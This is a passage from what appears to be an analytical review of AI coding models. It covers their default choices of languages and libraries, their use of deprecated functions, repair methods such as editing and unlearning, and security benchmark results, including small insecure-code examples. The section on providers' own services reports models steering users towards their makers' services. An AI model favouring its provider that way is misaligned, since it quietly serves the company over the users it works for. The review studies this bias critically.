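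Twist and colleagues suspect that developers favour Python when assembling training corpora or encourage its use in post-training. According to *Multi-LCB*, the widely used coding benchmark LiveCodeBench tested only Python. Companies seeking high scores would therefore have had good reason to train their models heavily in that language. If developers did favour Python, models' default use of it results in large part from decisions that companies could make differently in future.

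### Libraries and tools

The same study tested models' choice of libraries with 525 Python tasks that didn't name the libraries in the reference solution. The reference solutions to 305 of these tasks didn't use NumPy, a library for numerical work, but models used it in 192 of those 305. Models used pandas, a data library from 2010, in 58 per cent of tasks and never used Polars, a fast-growing rival from 2020. The prompt told the models to use an external library, which encourages unnecessary use, although Twist and colleagues found similar preferences with other wordings.

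They also see a lack of diversity in each model's use of only 32 to 39 different libraries. That criticism seems unfair, because the reference solutions used only 34. The bias towards older libraries is better supported. When asked to start a web server project in Python, the models chose Flask (released in 2010) in 88 per cent of responses and FastAPI (2018) in 9 per cent, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI slightly more often than Flask.

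Temperature may also have affected how much library choice varied. The open models ran at their default temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7 and repeatedly used the same few libraries, while the closed models ran at 1.0 and varied more. The two groups also differ in size and training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

More recent evidence comes from Amplifying, a company that studies coding agents and helps makers of developer tools get agents to find and use their products. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent open-ended requests that named no tool, such as "add user authentication", in four new projects. They repeated each request three times with each of three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) and collected 2,430 responses, of which 2,073 had an identifiable main choice.

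In some categories, the agent nearly always chose the same tool. The payment service Stripe accounted for 91 per cent of the choices in its category, and GitHub Actions, which runs tests and releases automatically, accounted for 94 per cent. But the tool chosen most was often not the oldest or best known. In 88 choices of a tool for managing data in web interfaces, the agent never chose Redux, long a standard option, although it mentioned Redux 23 times. For testing, it chose Vitest 101 times and the more established Jest 7 times.

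These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model simply repeats the most common older examples, since years of code written with Redux did not make it the default. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot separate a tool's quality from its frequency in the training data. Newer tools may dominate recent examples, for instance, or post-training may have favoured them.

The agent wrote its own solution in 12 per cent of cases instead of choosing a tool. It did so every time for authentication in the Python project, combining password and login-token libraries with its own code. This may affect security more than a preference for one tool over another, because login code is easy to get subtly wrong.

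The agent's choice depended heavily on the project. Asked how to deploy an application, it always recommended the hosting company Vercel in the JavaScript web projects, but in the Python project it recommended Railway 82 per cent of the time. Rewording a request had less effect, and the choice stayed the same in 76 per cent of cases on average. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025), which looks at changes that agents proposed to real projects, also supports the view that the project matters. It found that agents imported a broad set of libraries and largely followed the norms of each language's community. The narrow habits in Twist's results may therefore apply mainly to isolated tasks and new projects.

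Amplifying has since tested newer models, comparing the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 5, and found that the same questions produced different choices in English and in Chinese. This fits the mechanism well, since Chinese text about programming presumably recommends different tools. Another Amplifying study found that OpenAI's agent Dots builds applications on OpenAI's own platform by default, which popularity in the training data would not predict.

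### Providers' own services

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) showed that when a request doesn't specify a provider, models favour particular companies' services, for example Google Cloud over Microsoft Azure. The services' popularity could explain this preference. To find out whether models favour the companies that made them, researchers need to know how often a model from an unconnected company picks the same service.

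In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Melih Catal and colleagues compared ten models tied to companies that sell services with three controls from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. They used 20 kinds of task for which several companies offer comparable services. In one task, which involved passing messages between parts of a program, Amazon's Nova Pro wrote code for Amazon's message service, while the other models shown in the example used Google's. The bias score is the rate at which a model picks its own provider's services minus the average rate at which the controls pick them. A service's general popularity raises both rates, so the subtraction removes most of its effect.

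Six of the ten models had a statistically significant bias towards their own provider, of up to 18.8 percentage points. When agents wrote whole projects of ten files, the bias reached 39.2 points. Early choices also tended to persist. In the strongest case, when the first file used the provider's services, 90.3 per cent of later files with unrelated jobs did too. Some of this persistence may come from the model having the same preference in each file, rather than from the first file influencing the rest.

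*What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared how OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code responded to identical requests. Anthropic owns Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and Claude Code recommended it in 19 of 30 responses, while Codex did so in 4. OpenAI owns Statsig, a service for testing new features on some users first. Codex recommended it in 27 per cent of 75 responses, while Claude Code mentioned it in 28 per cent but never recommended it.

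Ong notes that this doesn't prove deliberate steering, since documentation and the make-up of the training data could produce the same gaps. The samples are also small. Still, Claude Code chose Bun over Node.js most of the time, even though Node.js is the established option and must be far more common in almost any collection of JavaScript projects. Whatever the cause, something in how these systems are made can outweigh how often a tool appears in the training data. That is bad for the neutrality of coding agents, but it also means that a company could probably move a default towards a safer option.

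### How well models write each language

Models also write some languages better than others when the language is chosen for them. Gu and colleagues base their rich-get-richer argument on a test in which five models attempted 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, in each of nine languages. The researchers submitted each answer once, without corrections. They reported large gaps for all five models between five popular languages (Python, C++, C, Java and JavaScript) and four less popular ones (Go, Rust, Erlang and Racket).

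The reported gaps don't match the pass rates in the same paper. For DeepSeek-V3, the best performer, the average is 76.3 per cent for the popular languages and 48.3 for the others. That makes a gap of 28.0 points, but Gu and colleagues report 44.8. The same problem affects the other models:

| Model | Reported gap (points) | Gap calculated from pass rates | Calculated gap without Erlang and Racket |
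|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3 | 35.6 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.5 | 31.6 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 26.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-Turbo | 28.9 | 22.4 | 14.3 |

The reported figures come from paired tests on the same problems, which should produce the same averages unless the tests grouped or weighted the languages differently. The corrected gaps are still large, but Erlang and Racket account for most of the difference. Without those two languages, the gap for DeepSeek-V3 almost disappears.

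The division into popular and less popular languages is also questionable. By the paper's count of GitHub projects with over 100 stars, Go has 45,000, C has 42,000 and Rust has 38,000, so C belongs with Go and Rust at least as much as with Python, which has 185,000. Erlang has 1,200 and Racket has 450. DeepSeek-V3 solved between 68 and 80 per cent of the problems in each of the seven larger languages, and between 21 and 24 per cent in Erlang and Racket. These results suggest that a model needs a certain amount of code to learn a language, and that more code beyond that point helps much less.

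Some of the failures may not be due to poor knowledge of the language. All 3,011 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's Erlang answers failed to compile or crashed. None ran and gave a wrong result, which suggests that a mistake in the expected format might be partly to blame. A coding agent would have seen the error messages and tried again.

Gu and colleagues also ran a second set of tasks in which the tools could try again. They asked three coding tools to build 17 ordinary applications, such as a library management system, with each of six combinations of frameworks (libraries that supply an application's basic structure). The person running the test helped only by passing error messages back to the tools. The tools usually succeeded within three attempts with Django, a long-established Python framework, but often needed more than five, or failed, with the newer pairing of Svelte and FastAPI. They also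 did badly with Rust's web frameworks.

Svelte and FastAPI each have about as many GitHub stars as Django, so current popularity doesn't explain the result. Django has several times as many questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow as the newer frameworks, and this larger body of explanations may account for the result. However, Django also handles the whole application in one language, while Svelte with FastAPI combines JavaScript and Python, which leaves more room for mistakes.

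With 2026 models, a language's scarcity in training data now mostly affects how much text a model produces to solve an ordinary programming problem, rather than whether it succeeds. Wu and colleagues gave agents 100 contest problems in each of four languages, along with tests they could run as they worked. The five models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy hardly depended on the language, except that Google's Gemma 4 did much worse in OCaml, the rarest of the four. But every model produced more text in OCaml than in Python, by 28 to 69 per cent. In Rust, GLM-5.2 produced 57 per cent more than in Python and Qwen3.6 produced 20 per cent more, while Gemma showed no significant difference.

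Java also cost 34 per cent more than Python with GLM-5.2 and 21 per cent more with Qwen3.6, although The Stack v2 contains about as much Java as Python. Corpus size therefore explains only part of the extra cost. Contest problems are short and come with clear tests, so the gap could be larger in a big project that depends on many libraries.

Davenport (2026), in *Why Elixir Is the Best Language for LLMs*, argues that a small training corpus needn't be a handicap. He cites Tencent's AutoCodeBench benchmark, in which at least one model solved 97.5 per cent of the problems in Elixir, a fairly rare language, but only 63.3 per cent of those in Python. The benchmark has about 196 problems for each language, which appear to differ between languages. If so, the Python problems may be harder, and the comparison is weak evidence about the languages.

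How well models write a language can affect whether developers choose it, if they take that skill into account. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) proposes adding models' skill with a technology to the usual criteria for picking one. Under this rule, developers would have a strong reason to avoid a language that models could barely write. An extra 20 per cent in model usage is a much weaker reason to avoid Rust, especially for a company that would otherwise spend money fixing memory errors.

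### Rust and C

When a prompt for a new project doesn't name a language, models usually choose Python or JavaScript, both of which are memory-safe. Even in projects that Twist and colleagues selected because they favour faster languages, C or C++ seldom came first. For new projects, this evidence mostly contradicts the simplest form of the worry about languages, that models trained on decades of C will keep producing C.

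When a prompt leaves the language or library open, models do seem to choose options that are common in their training data, often contradicting their own recommendations. In low-level programming, the common options are C and C++, which are not memory-safe. A default towards Python doesn't help someone writing a device driver, which needs a low-level language.

Avoiding Rust made sense for some older models because they were less likely to write it correctly. GPT-4o mini, which appears in both studies, solved 24 per cent of Gu and colleagues' problems in Rust, 38 per cent in C and 42 per cent in C++. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71 per cent in Rust, 68 per cent in C and 79 per cent in C++, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also did better in Rust than in C. With models like these two, a developer starting a low-level program can ask for Rust with little or no loss of correctness compared with C, but this doesn't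 make existing C programs safer.

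## Why models call outdated library functions

Library functions give a cleaner test of the effect of prevalence than languages do. People can argue about whether Python suits a trading platform, but when a library's maintainers deprecate a function, they normally publish the date and name the replacement. Researchers can then give a model unfinished code and see which function it calls. If models mostly repeat what is common in their training data, they should favour the old function as long as old calls outnumber new ones in that data.

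### A deprecated call that is also dangerous

YAML is a text format that many programs use for their settings, and PyYAML is a widely used Python library for reading it. It offers an old and a safer way to do so:

```python
import yaml

yaml.load(text)        # old form: could run code hidden in the text
yaml.safe_load(text)   # builds only plain data, such as lists and numbers
```

A YAML document can attach a type to a value. Before PyYAML 5.1, `yaml.load` called without a `Loader` argument accepted types that referred to any Python function, so an attacker's settings file could make the program run a system command. Version 5.1 deprecated calling `yaml.load` without that argument in March 2019, and version 6.0 made it an error in October 2021.

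A model that learned `yaml.load(text)` from older code will now produce a program that fails with an error about a missing `Loader` argument. The fix may not be safe, because `yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.Loader)` removes the error but brings back the old danger.

Most deprecated functions are not security risks. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual reasons for deprecation, which include making code more readable, reducing redundancy and fixing functional bugs. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, deprecated `torch.gels` in August 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq`, which it deprecated in June 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Someone who uses an old name may have to change it later, but an attacker gains nothing. The experiments below mostly concern functions like these, so they show how strongly old code influences models but provide little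 evidence of how much of the output is insecure.

Outdated library versions are a more direct security problem than outdated functions, because a program that calls only current functions can still install a release with a known flaw. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) records which versions models specify under normal use.

### Old and new calls in 2024

Wang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries and searched public code for places that call either one. They made 28,125 prompts by cutting the code off just before each call, then asked seven models to write the next line. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 7B, are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

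In the best-known result, models used the deprecated function in 25 to 38 per cent of the completions that contained either that function or its replacement. Only 9 to 23 per cent of all completions contained either one, so deprecated calls made up roughly 3 to 8 per cent of the total.

Old calls were a minority in public code too. Wang and colleagues found 9,022 places that used an old function and 19,103 that used a new one, so 32 per cent were old. The models used old functions at close to the same rate, which looks like faithful copying (a *k* of about 1 in the worked model). But the prompts came from the same code, which explains some of the match. The models chose the old function 70 to 90 per cent of the time in code whose author had used it, but only 9 to 18 per cent of the time in code whose author had used the new one.

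The surrounding code thus mattered far more than the overall majority. A breakdown by library supports this:

| Library | Old calls in public code | Similarity of surrounding code | Old calls in model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 14% | 0.09 | 30–50% |
| NumPy | 16% | 0.06 | under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 24% | 0.08 | under 25% |
| seaborn | 40% | 0.05 | 20–60% |
| PyTorch | 42% | 0.13 | 50–70% |
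| scikit-learn | 45% | 0.06 | under 20% |
| pandas | 50% | 0.19 | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 61% | 0.67 | 40–100% |

The similarity score, from 0 to 1, compares the variable and function names around old calls with those around new ones. The last column gives the approximate range across models.

Prevalence explains some of the pattern, since Transformers and pandas have the largest shares of old calls in public code and some of the highest rates in models' output. It doesn't explain scikit-learn, where old calls are common in public code but rare in the output, or SciPy, where they are rare in public code but common in the output. Wang and colleagues argue that models struggle when the old and new functions appear in similar code. For example, PyTorch moved many functions to a new module without changing how they work, so the preceding lines give a model few clues about which name to use.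 This explanation seems right for Transformers and PyTorch but doesn't fit seaborn. The results for NumPy, SciPy and seaborn rest on only three or four pairs of functions each.

### When the prompt contradicts the training data

Outdated knowledge would matter less if models stopped relying on it when told about a change. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 270 real changes to Python libraries, of which 45 deprecated or removed a function, 128 modified one and 97 added one. The changes came from versions released after December 2023, later than the training data of the 11 models tested. Those models were GPT-4o mini and various sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen.

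Each prompt briefly described a change and asked for a short program that used the updated function. Some prompts also included the official documentation. GPT-5 mini judged whether each program used the update at all, and agreed with human judges on 91.4 per cent of a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran the programs that passed, using the library version that introduced the change.

| Prompt | Used the update | Ran, among those | Used it and ran, among all |
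|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 75% | 43% | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 93% | 66% | 58% |
| The same, plus instructions to reason and check the result | 95% | 74% | 67% |

The last column comes from adding up the counts for every model. The other two columns average the results for the three types of change, so multiplying them doesn't give exactly the same figure.

Few of the failures involved the old function. With the fullest prompt, the models ignored the update in 195 of 2,970 programs. About 32 of those used only the old function and another 24 used both old and new, together less than 2 per cent of all programs. For the 45 deprecated functions, the models failed to adopt the replacement in 3 of 495 attempts.

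Without documentation, the models used outdated functions much more often. Given only a short description of the change, they used the replacement for a deprecated function 59 per cent of the time on average, and CodeLlama 13B did so 16 per cent of the time.

Models had more trouble with modified functions than with deprecated ones, often because they called the right function without accounting for the change to its parameters. Similar names could also cause errors. When prompted to use NumPy's new function `unique_values`, GPT-4o mini called the older `unique` and named a variable `unique_values`.

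Nearly half of the remaining crashes were unrelated to the update, although Ashik and colleagues emphasise that outdated patterns persist. Many of these models were small, and they also made ordinary programming mistakes.

### Newer models and agents

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to fill in missing calls in real code, name functions from descriptions and recall the functions' parameters. The study compared stable functions, which were the same in every version, with evolving ones, which maintainers had added, changed or deprecated.

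| Model | Score on stable functions | Score on evolving functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |

The gap was widest for the newest library versions. Stating the project's library version didn't help, but describing what the missing function does raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues present this gain as a benefit of documentation, but the description also makes clear which function the programmer wanted, so it would probably help with stable functions too.

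When these models chose the wrong function, they almost never chose one that belonged only to another version. Outdated knowledge appeared more often in the parameters they recalled, of which generally 6 to 14 per cent came from other versions. However, this benchmark can miss some deprecated calls because it treats a function as current as long as it stays in the library's public documentation.

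The models had no tools and, in the main tests, no time to reason. Cipollone and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an agent looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and an old function that still runs does not reveal such a gap. This argument is fair for silent changes, but an agent that runs its code also sees warnings and crashes, which these models did not.

Other version-specific benchmarks differ in what they count as success. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) runs programs under both old and new library versions and discards tasks where the same solution works in both. This catches incompatible code but can miss deprecated functions, which often keep working for years. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) therefore scores some tasks twice, once accepting deprecated functions and once rejecting them. In tests of moving code between versions,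 one method solved 80 per cent of tasks under the first score and 50 per cent under the second. A company that rewarded its model only for code that runs would also reward many of those deprecated calls.

Results for agents are scarce. *SWE-Chain* (2026) tested eight frontier models as coding agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on upgrading packages from one release to the next, which is a different problem from choosing between an old function and its replacement. Nobody seems to have published how often a current agent leaves deprecated calls in code that it has run and tested. That rate would be more informative about today's tools than any of the rates above.

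### Repairs that leave the model unchanged

The simplest repair replaces the old function as the model writes. In Wang and colleagues' version, a program checks the output against a list of deprecated functions. When it finds one, it deletes the call and everything after it, inserts the new function's name and has the model continue. This fixed more than 85 per cent of deprecated calls in the open models. Adding a note about the replacement to the prompt worked less well.

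Substitution leaves the old knowledge in the model, so the program has to catch the same mistake every time. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that substitution also took 1.8 to 3.3 seconds per completion, about twice as long as using a model they had edited to use the new functions.

Putting documentation in the prompt also leaves the model's old knowledge in place. The skills that some library projects publish for agents work similarly. The main drawbacks are a longer prompt and the work of finding the right page. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tests a system that retrieves documentation and checks the generated code against it. Across 300 tasks, five models, including GPT-5, used deprecated libraries 373 times in total with ordinary prompts and 192 times with the system. This is a large improvement,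 but about half of the uses remained even with the right information available.

### Repairs that change the model

Model editing adjusts a small part of a trained model to correct a particular piece of knowledge. Lin and colleagues tried ten existing methods on three models with at most 3 billion parameters. The most successful, AdaLoRA, taught the models the new functions but also disturbed about half of their unrelated completions. The researchers then designed a variant, AdaLoRA-L, that leaves alone the layers that matter for every function and edits those that matter mainly for the function being updated. An edit took 3.8 seconds on average, and unrelated completions kept the right function 80 to 88 per cent of the time.

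Lin and colleagues argue that editing also produces more accurate function arguments than substitution, but this advantage seems to disappear outside the examples used for the edits. On those examples, which the edits had trained the models to complete, the edited models wrote the whole line correctly 64 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 13 to 23 per cent for substitution. In different code that needed the same functions, the rates were 10 to 21 per cent for editing and 14 to 23 per cent for substitution. Substitution also produced the right function name about 97 per cent of the time in that code, compared with 74 to 84 per cent for editing, although editing remains faster.

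Unlearning tries to make the old call less likely without specifying a replacement. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on three small models. Gradient difference performed best overall. It trains a model away from completions that use the old function and towards other completions the model had already produced. The table shows how often the models used the old function and how they scored on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. The last column shows AdaLoRA-L editing for comparison.

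| Model | Old function, before → after unlearning | HumanEval before | After unlearning | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 33.5% → 5.4% | 51.8 | 51.2 | 4.3 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 28.3% → 3.8% | 31.7 | 31.1 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 30.2% → 2.0% | 57.3 | 57.9 | 0.0 |

Gradient difference took just over eight hours per model on a single graphics processor. Training on random answers took about half as long and almost eliminated calls to the old functions, but it reduced Qwen's HumanEval score to 0.6.

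The last column contradicts Lin and colleagues, who found that AdaLoRA-L left HumanEval scores almost unchanged. Three researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference. Lin and colleagues report side effects per edit, while Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to large-scale, repeated editing. A single edit probably does little harm, but thousands of them ruin the model. If so, editing is better suited to urgently correcting one dangerous function than to updating a model's general knowledge of libraries.

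Unlearning has a different weakness, since a model may avoid the old function without adopting the new one. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, found this with StarCoder2 on code written for the old functions. Ordinary unlearning cut the share of completions that used the old function from 57 to 12 per cent, but raised the share that used neither function from 35 to 70 per cent. Some of those completions may have been good, since there is often more than one way to continue a program.

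Tran and colleagues propose contrastive unlearning, which penalises the old call and trains the model to prefer the replacement in the same place. After this training, StarCoder2 used the old function 4 per cent of the time and the new one 52 per cent of the time. With ordinary unlearning, it used the new one 19 per cent of the time. Its HumanEval score fell from 18.0 to 15.2 with contrastive unlearning, a larger loss than the "minor degradation" the researchers describe.

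Editing and unlearning do change what the model stores, but a low rate of calls to deprecated functions doesn't prove that the old knowledge is gone. The model may just use it less on prompts like those in the test. All these experiments used small open models, and a company with a frontier model would more likely handle deprecated functions in its regular post-training.

### A lag of more than one training run

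Deprecated functions don't fit the strict definition of lock-in very well, since a developer can usually switch to the replacements with little effort, whether or not others do. Outdated calls are already a minority in much public code, and models given good documentation rarely keep using them.

Models can keep calling outdated functions even after training on newer data. Qwen2.5-Coder's training data extend to February 2024, and maintainers had deprecated every function in Liu and colleagues' unlearning test before then. The model still called the old function in a third of its completions, though Liu and colleagues had selected prompts on which it sometimes did so. New training data add examples of the replacement without removing the old ones. Developers also leave many old calls in their code, and Wang and colleagues cite a finding that only 22 per cent are eventually updated.

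More recent training data seem to help. After unlearning, StarCoder2 still used the old function 16 per cent of the time if it was deprecated after the training data ended, compared with 3.5 per cent if it was deprecated before. DeepSeek-Coder showed a similar difference, though the groups of functions deprecated after the cutoff contained only three and seven functions. Cipollone and colleagues also found that newer generations of models had narrowed the gap between stable and evolving functions. The use of outdated functions will probably decline over several training runs, much like the worked model's slow return to people's own choices when *k* is 1.

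Maintainers can speed this up by removing the old function. Since PyYAML's change, an agent that runs the plain `yaml.load` under a current version gets an error immediately. Python's `tempfile.mktemp`, by contrast, was deprecated in 2003 but still ran without an error or a warning more than twenty years later. It returns a name for a temporary file without creating the file, so an attacker may be able to create one with that name first. A function like this could stay in models' output for a very long time unless its maintainers delete it.

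## How secure model-written code is when nobody asks for security

Vulnerable patterns, such as database queries built by joining strings, usually trigger no warning, so researchers have to look for them. They give a model ordinary programming tasks without mentioning security, then check the finished code. Published pass rates for 2026 models range from 24 to 96 per cent, mostly because the tests measure different things.

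In the best-known early test, from 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub's Copilot tasks in which a security mistake was likely. According to *VibeGuard* (2026), Copilot wrote vulnerable code in about 40 per cent of them. That version of Copilot suggested code for a programmer to review, and its model is many generations old, so the figure is out of date. Most of the tests below use the same basic method.

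### The Veracode test

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws, has repeated the same test since 2025. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four vulnerability classes. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing what it should do. The comment doesn't mention security, and both secure and insecure code would fit it. Veracode then runs its static analysis tool on the code, and the model passes if the tool doesn't find the flaw.

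Two of the classes are SQL injection and weak cryptography, which means using an algorithm that attackers can break. The other two are cross-site scripting (XSS) and log injection. XSS can occur when a web page includes text from a user, as in this JavaScript:

```js
greeting.innerHTML   = "Hello " + name;   // the browser may run code hidden in the name
greeting.textContent = "Hello " + name;   // the browser shows the name as plain text
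```

With the first line, an attacker can enter a "name" that runs code in another visitor's browser, perhaps to take over that visitor's session. Log injection is a similar problem in the records that a program keeps of its own activity. Here are two ways to record a failed login in Python:

```python
log.info("Failed login: %s", user)   # a line break in the name starts a new log entry
log.info("Failed login: %r", user)   # the line break appears as the characters \n
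```

An attacker can use the first version to write fake entries, which could mislead anyone who later investigates a break-in.

The average pass rate was 55 per cent in Veracode's first report, in July 2025, and again in the spring of 2026. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put it at 56 per cent in July. In October, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62 per cent, which it called the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared the top score of 73 per cent. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, lists the October results by class, shown here with those of earlier rounds:

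| Vulnerability class | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Average of the four classes | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Average that Veracode reports | 55% | 56% | 62% |

The result for SQL injection is encouraging. Joining strings to build a query is a classic bad habit in old code, yet models now avoid it in about five tasks out of six without a reminder. They avoid the other two injection flaws at low rates, possibly because a user's input is hard to trace through a program.

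Java's pass rate was 31 per cent in October, compared with 57 to 64 per cent for the other three languages. In the spring Veracode described Java's rate as stubbornly low, but in July it described Java as the language with the clearest improvement. The rate rose by only one percentage point in each of the last two rounds.

### What the 62 per cent average covers

The last two rows of the table should match, because each class makes up a quarter of the 80 tasks and the four class rates should therefore average to the overall rate. In October the class rates averaged 50 per cent, while the overall rate was 62 per cent. Vonk noticed this, and found that the four language rates also average only 53 per cent. He confirmed that the 18 models' individual scores average 62 per cent, so the error seems to be in the breakdowns by class and language.

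Veracode's July figures have the same problem. *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) gives average pass rates of 53 per cent for large models and 51 per cent for both medium and small ones. The average for all models has to fall between 51 and 53 per cent, so the reported 56 per cent must cover a different set of models or weight them differently.

The breakdowns may still include models from previous rounds, while the overall average covers only the newest. This is a guess, and Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) counts against it because it describes the 56 per cent as an average across more than 100 models. If the guess is right, current models avoid XSS much more often than the table suggests. For the 18 models to average 62 per cent with the other three class rates as published, they would have to avoid XSS about 64 per cent of the time. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol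 Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* gives a similar figure for the latest individual model, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 60 per cent, up from 50 per cent for GPT-5.5. Log injection remained a pronounced weakness for Sol.

The six-point rise since July is also hard to interpret because the set of models changed. Veracode tested 11 new models in July and 18 in October. Vonk points out that some of the gain may come from adding strong models.

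The record high score is doubtful too. Veracode's October announcement gives the previous high as 68 per cent, GPT-5.5's score in July, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72 per cent for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. With 80 tasks, only 58 passes, or 72.5 per cent, can round to either 72 or 73. If each model attempted each task once, GPT-5 Mini and the two new leaders had the same score.

Some of the larger changes also reflect only a few tasks. Veracode highlights a 15-point gain in Python from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but with only 20 Python tasks, that is a difference of three tasks. The gain in XSS is a difference of two.

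The top score hardly improved over the year, but more companies now have a model near it. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 scored 72 and 70 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49. Anthropic has since gained more than 20 points and drawn level with OpenAI, so developers who want a top-scoring model can now choose from more than one company. The weakest models in the October 2026 round still scored between 44 and 50 per cent.

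Veracode has a commercial interest in these results. Vonk notes that Veracode's October post recommends a mid-priced model combined with the company's scanner over the best model without one. This is a reason to be careful with Veracode's descriptions of its measurements, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. In the spring, for example, Veracode wrote that nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known vulnerabilities. The test can't show this, because Veracode chose only tasks where the code could easily be insecure, while most functions in a real program don't build a database query or encrypt anything.

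The average also depends heavily on which classes Veracode included. At the October class rates, the same models would average a pass rate of 86 per cent on a test with only cryptography and SQL injection, and 15 per cent on one with only XSS and log injection. The class rates are therefore more useful than the average, provided that Veracode clarifies which models they cover.

### Rebuilding features that once had flaws

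Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, set agents a harder test called SusVibes. In each of its 186 tasks, the agent gets the code of a real open-source project and a description of a feature that once contained a vulnerability, and has to rebuild that feature. The description is supposed to contain no security guidance, although one example asks for a "secure" method. Claude 4 Sonnet, using the agent program SWE-Agent, solved 11.8 per cent of the tasks both correctly and securely. Of the agent solutions that worked, 79.3 per cent were insecure.

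In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report published results for newer models on a 200-task version of SusVibes. He ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each in its maker's coding agent. Checkmarx, another company that sells security tools, initiated and funded the study. According to Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, Kabanov's organisation kept full control over the design and conclusions.

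The agents produced working code in 83 to 95 per cent of tasks, compared with 44 to 61 per cent for the previous generation, but the code was both working and secure in only 24 to 36 per cent. Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* also reports that 65 to 75 per cent of working solutions brought back the original vulnerability. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a model with secure, working code in 36 per cent of tasks and working code in at most 95 per cent would have had no more than 62 per cent of its working solutions insecure. Both sets of figures still show that most working solutions were insecure.

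One of the tasks comes from Starlette, a Python web framework. In 2023 its maintainers fixed a path traversal flaw. Such flaws let an attacker read files outside the folder a program is supposed to share, typically by putting `../` in a file name to move up a level. A coding agent that rebuilt the affected feature in 2026 reintroduced the flaw.

Checkmarx concludes that AI output is becoming less safe in practice. It argues that older agents' insecure code often didn't work, so nobody used it, whereas almost everything agents write now works and ends up in products. For Claude models, the gap between the share of solutions that work and the share that both work and are secure grew from 38 to 63 percentage points in one generation.

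This is a fair point about the amount of vulnerable code, but the share of solutions that both worked and were secure was at least twice what Zhao and colleagues found for Claude 4 Sonnet. The share of working solutions that were insecure was also somewhat lower, at 65 to 75 per cent compared with 79 per cent in their result. The comparison is rough because the agents and the number of tasks differ. Later models learn mainly from code that people keep, and people mostly keep code that works, so the insecure share of working code is the better figure for judging the training loop, and that share seems to be falling slowly.

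The study also included CyberSecEval, an older benchmark that uses short pieces of code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in one of the two tests, the model with the most correct code ranked last for security. Lagonsin and Checkmarx report that a one-line reminder to follow good security practice improved the SusVibes results by only 1 to 8 points.

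Another benchmark, SecureVibeBench, has 105 C and C++ tasks drawn from vulnerabilities found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to make them fail. NameOcean's *The Reality Check Week* reports that the best of five agents produced correct and secure code in 25 tasks (23.8 per cent). The other 80 include both code that didn't work and code that was insecure.

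Neither benchmark measures how often everyday code has flaws. Checkmarx acknowledges that the insecure approach is the natural way to build the features in the SusVibes tasks, and that agents would probably do better on ordinary work. The low scores do show that agents often write insecure code on such tasks, even when the flaw and its fix were public before the model's training.

### Attacking finished applications

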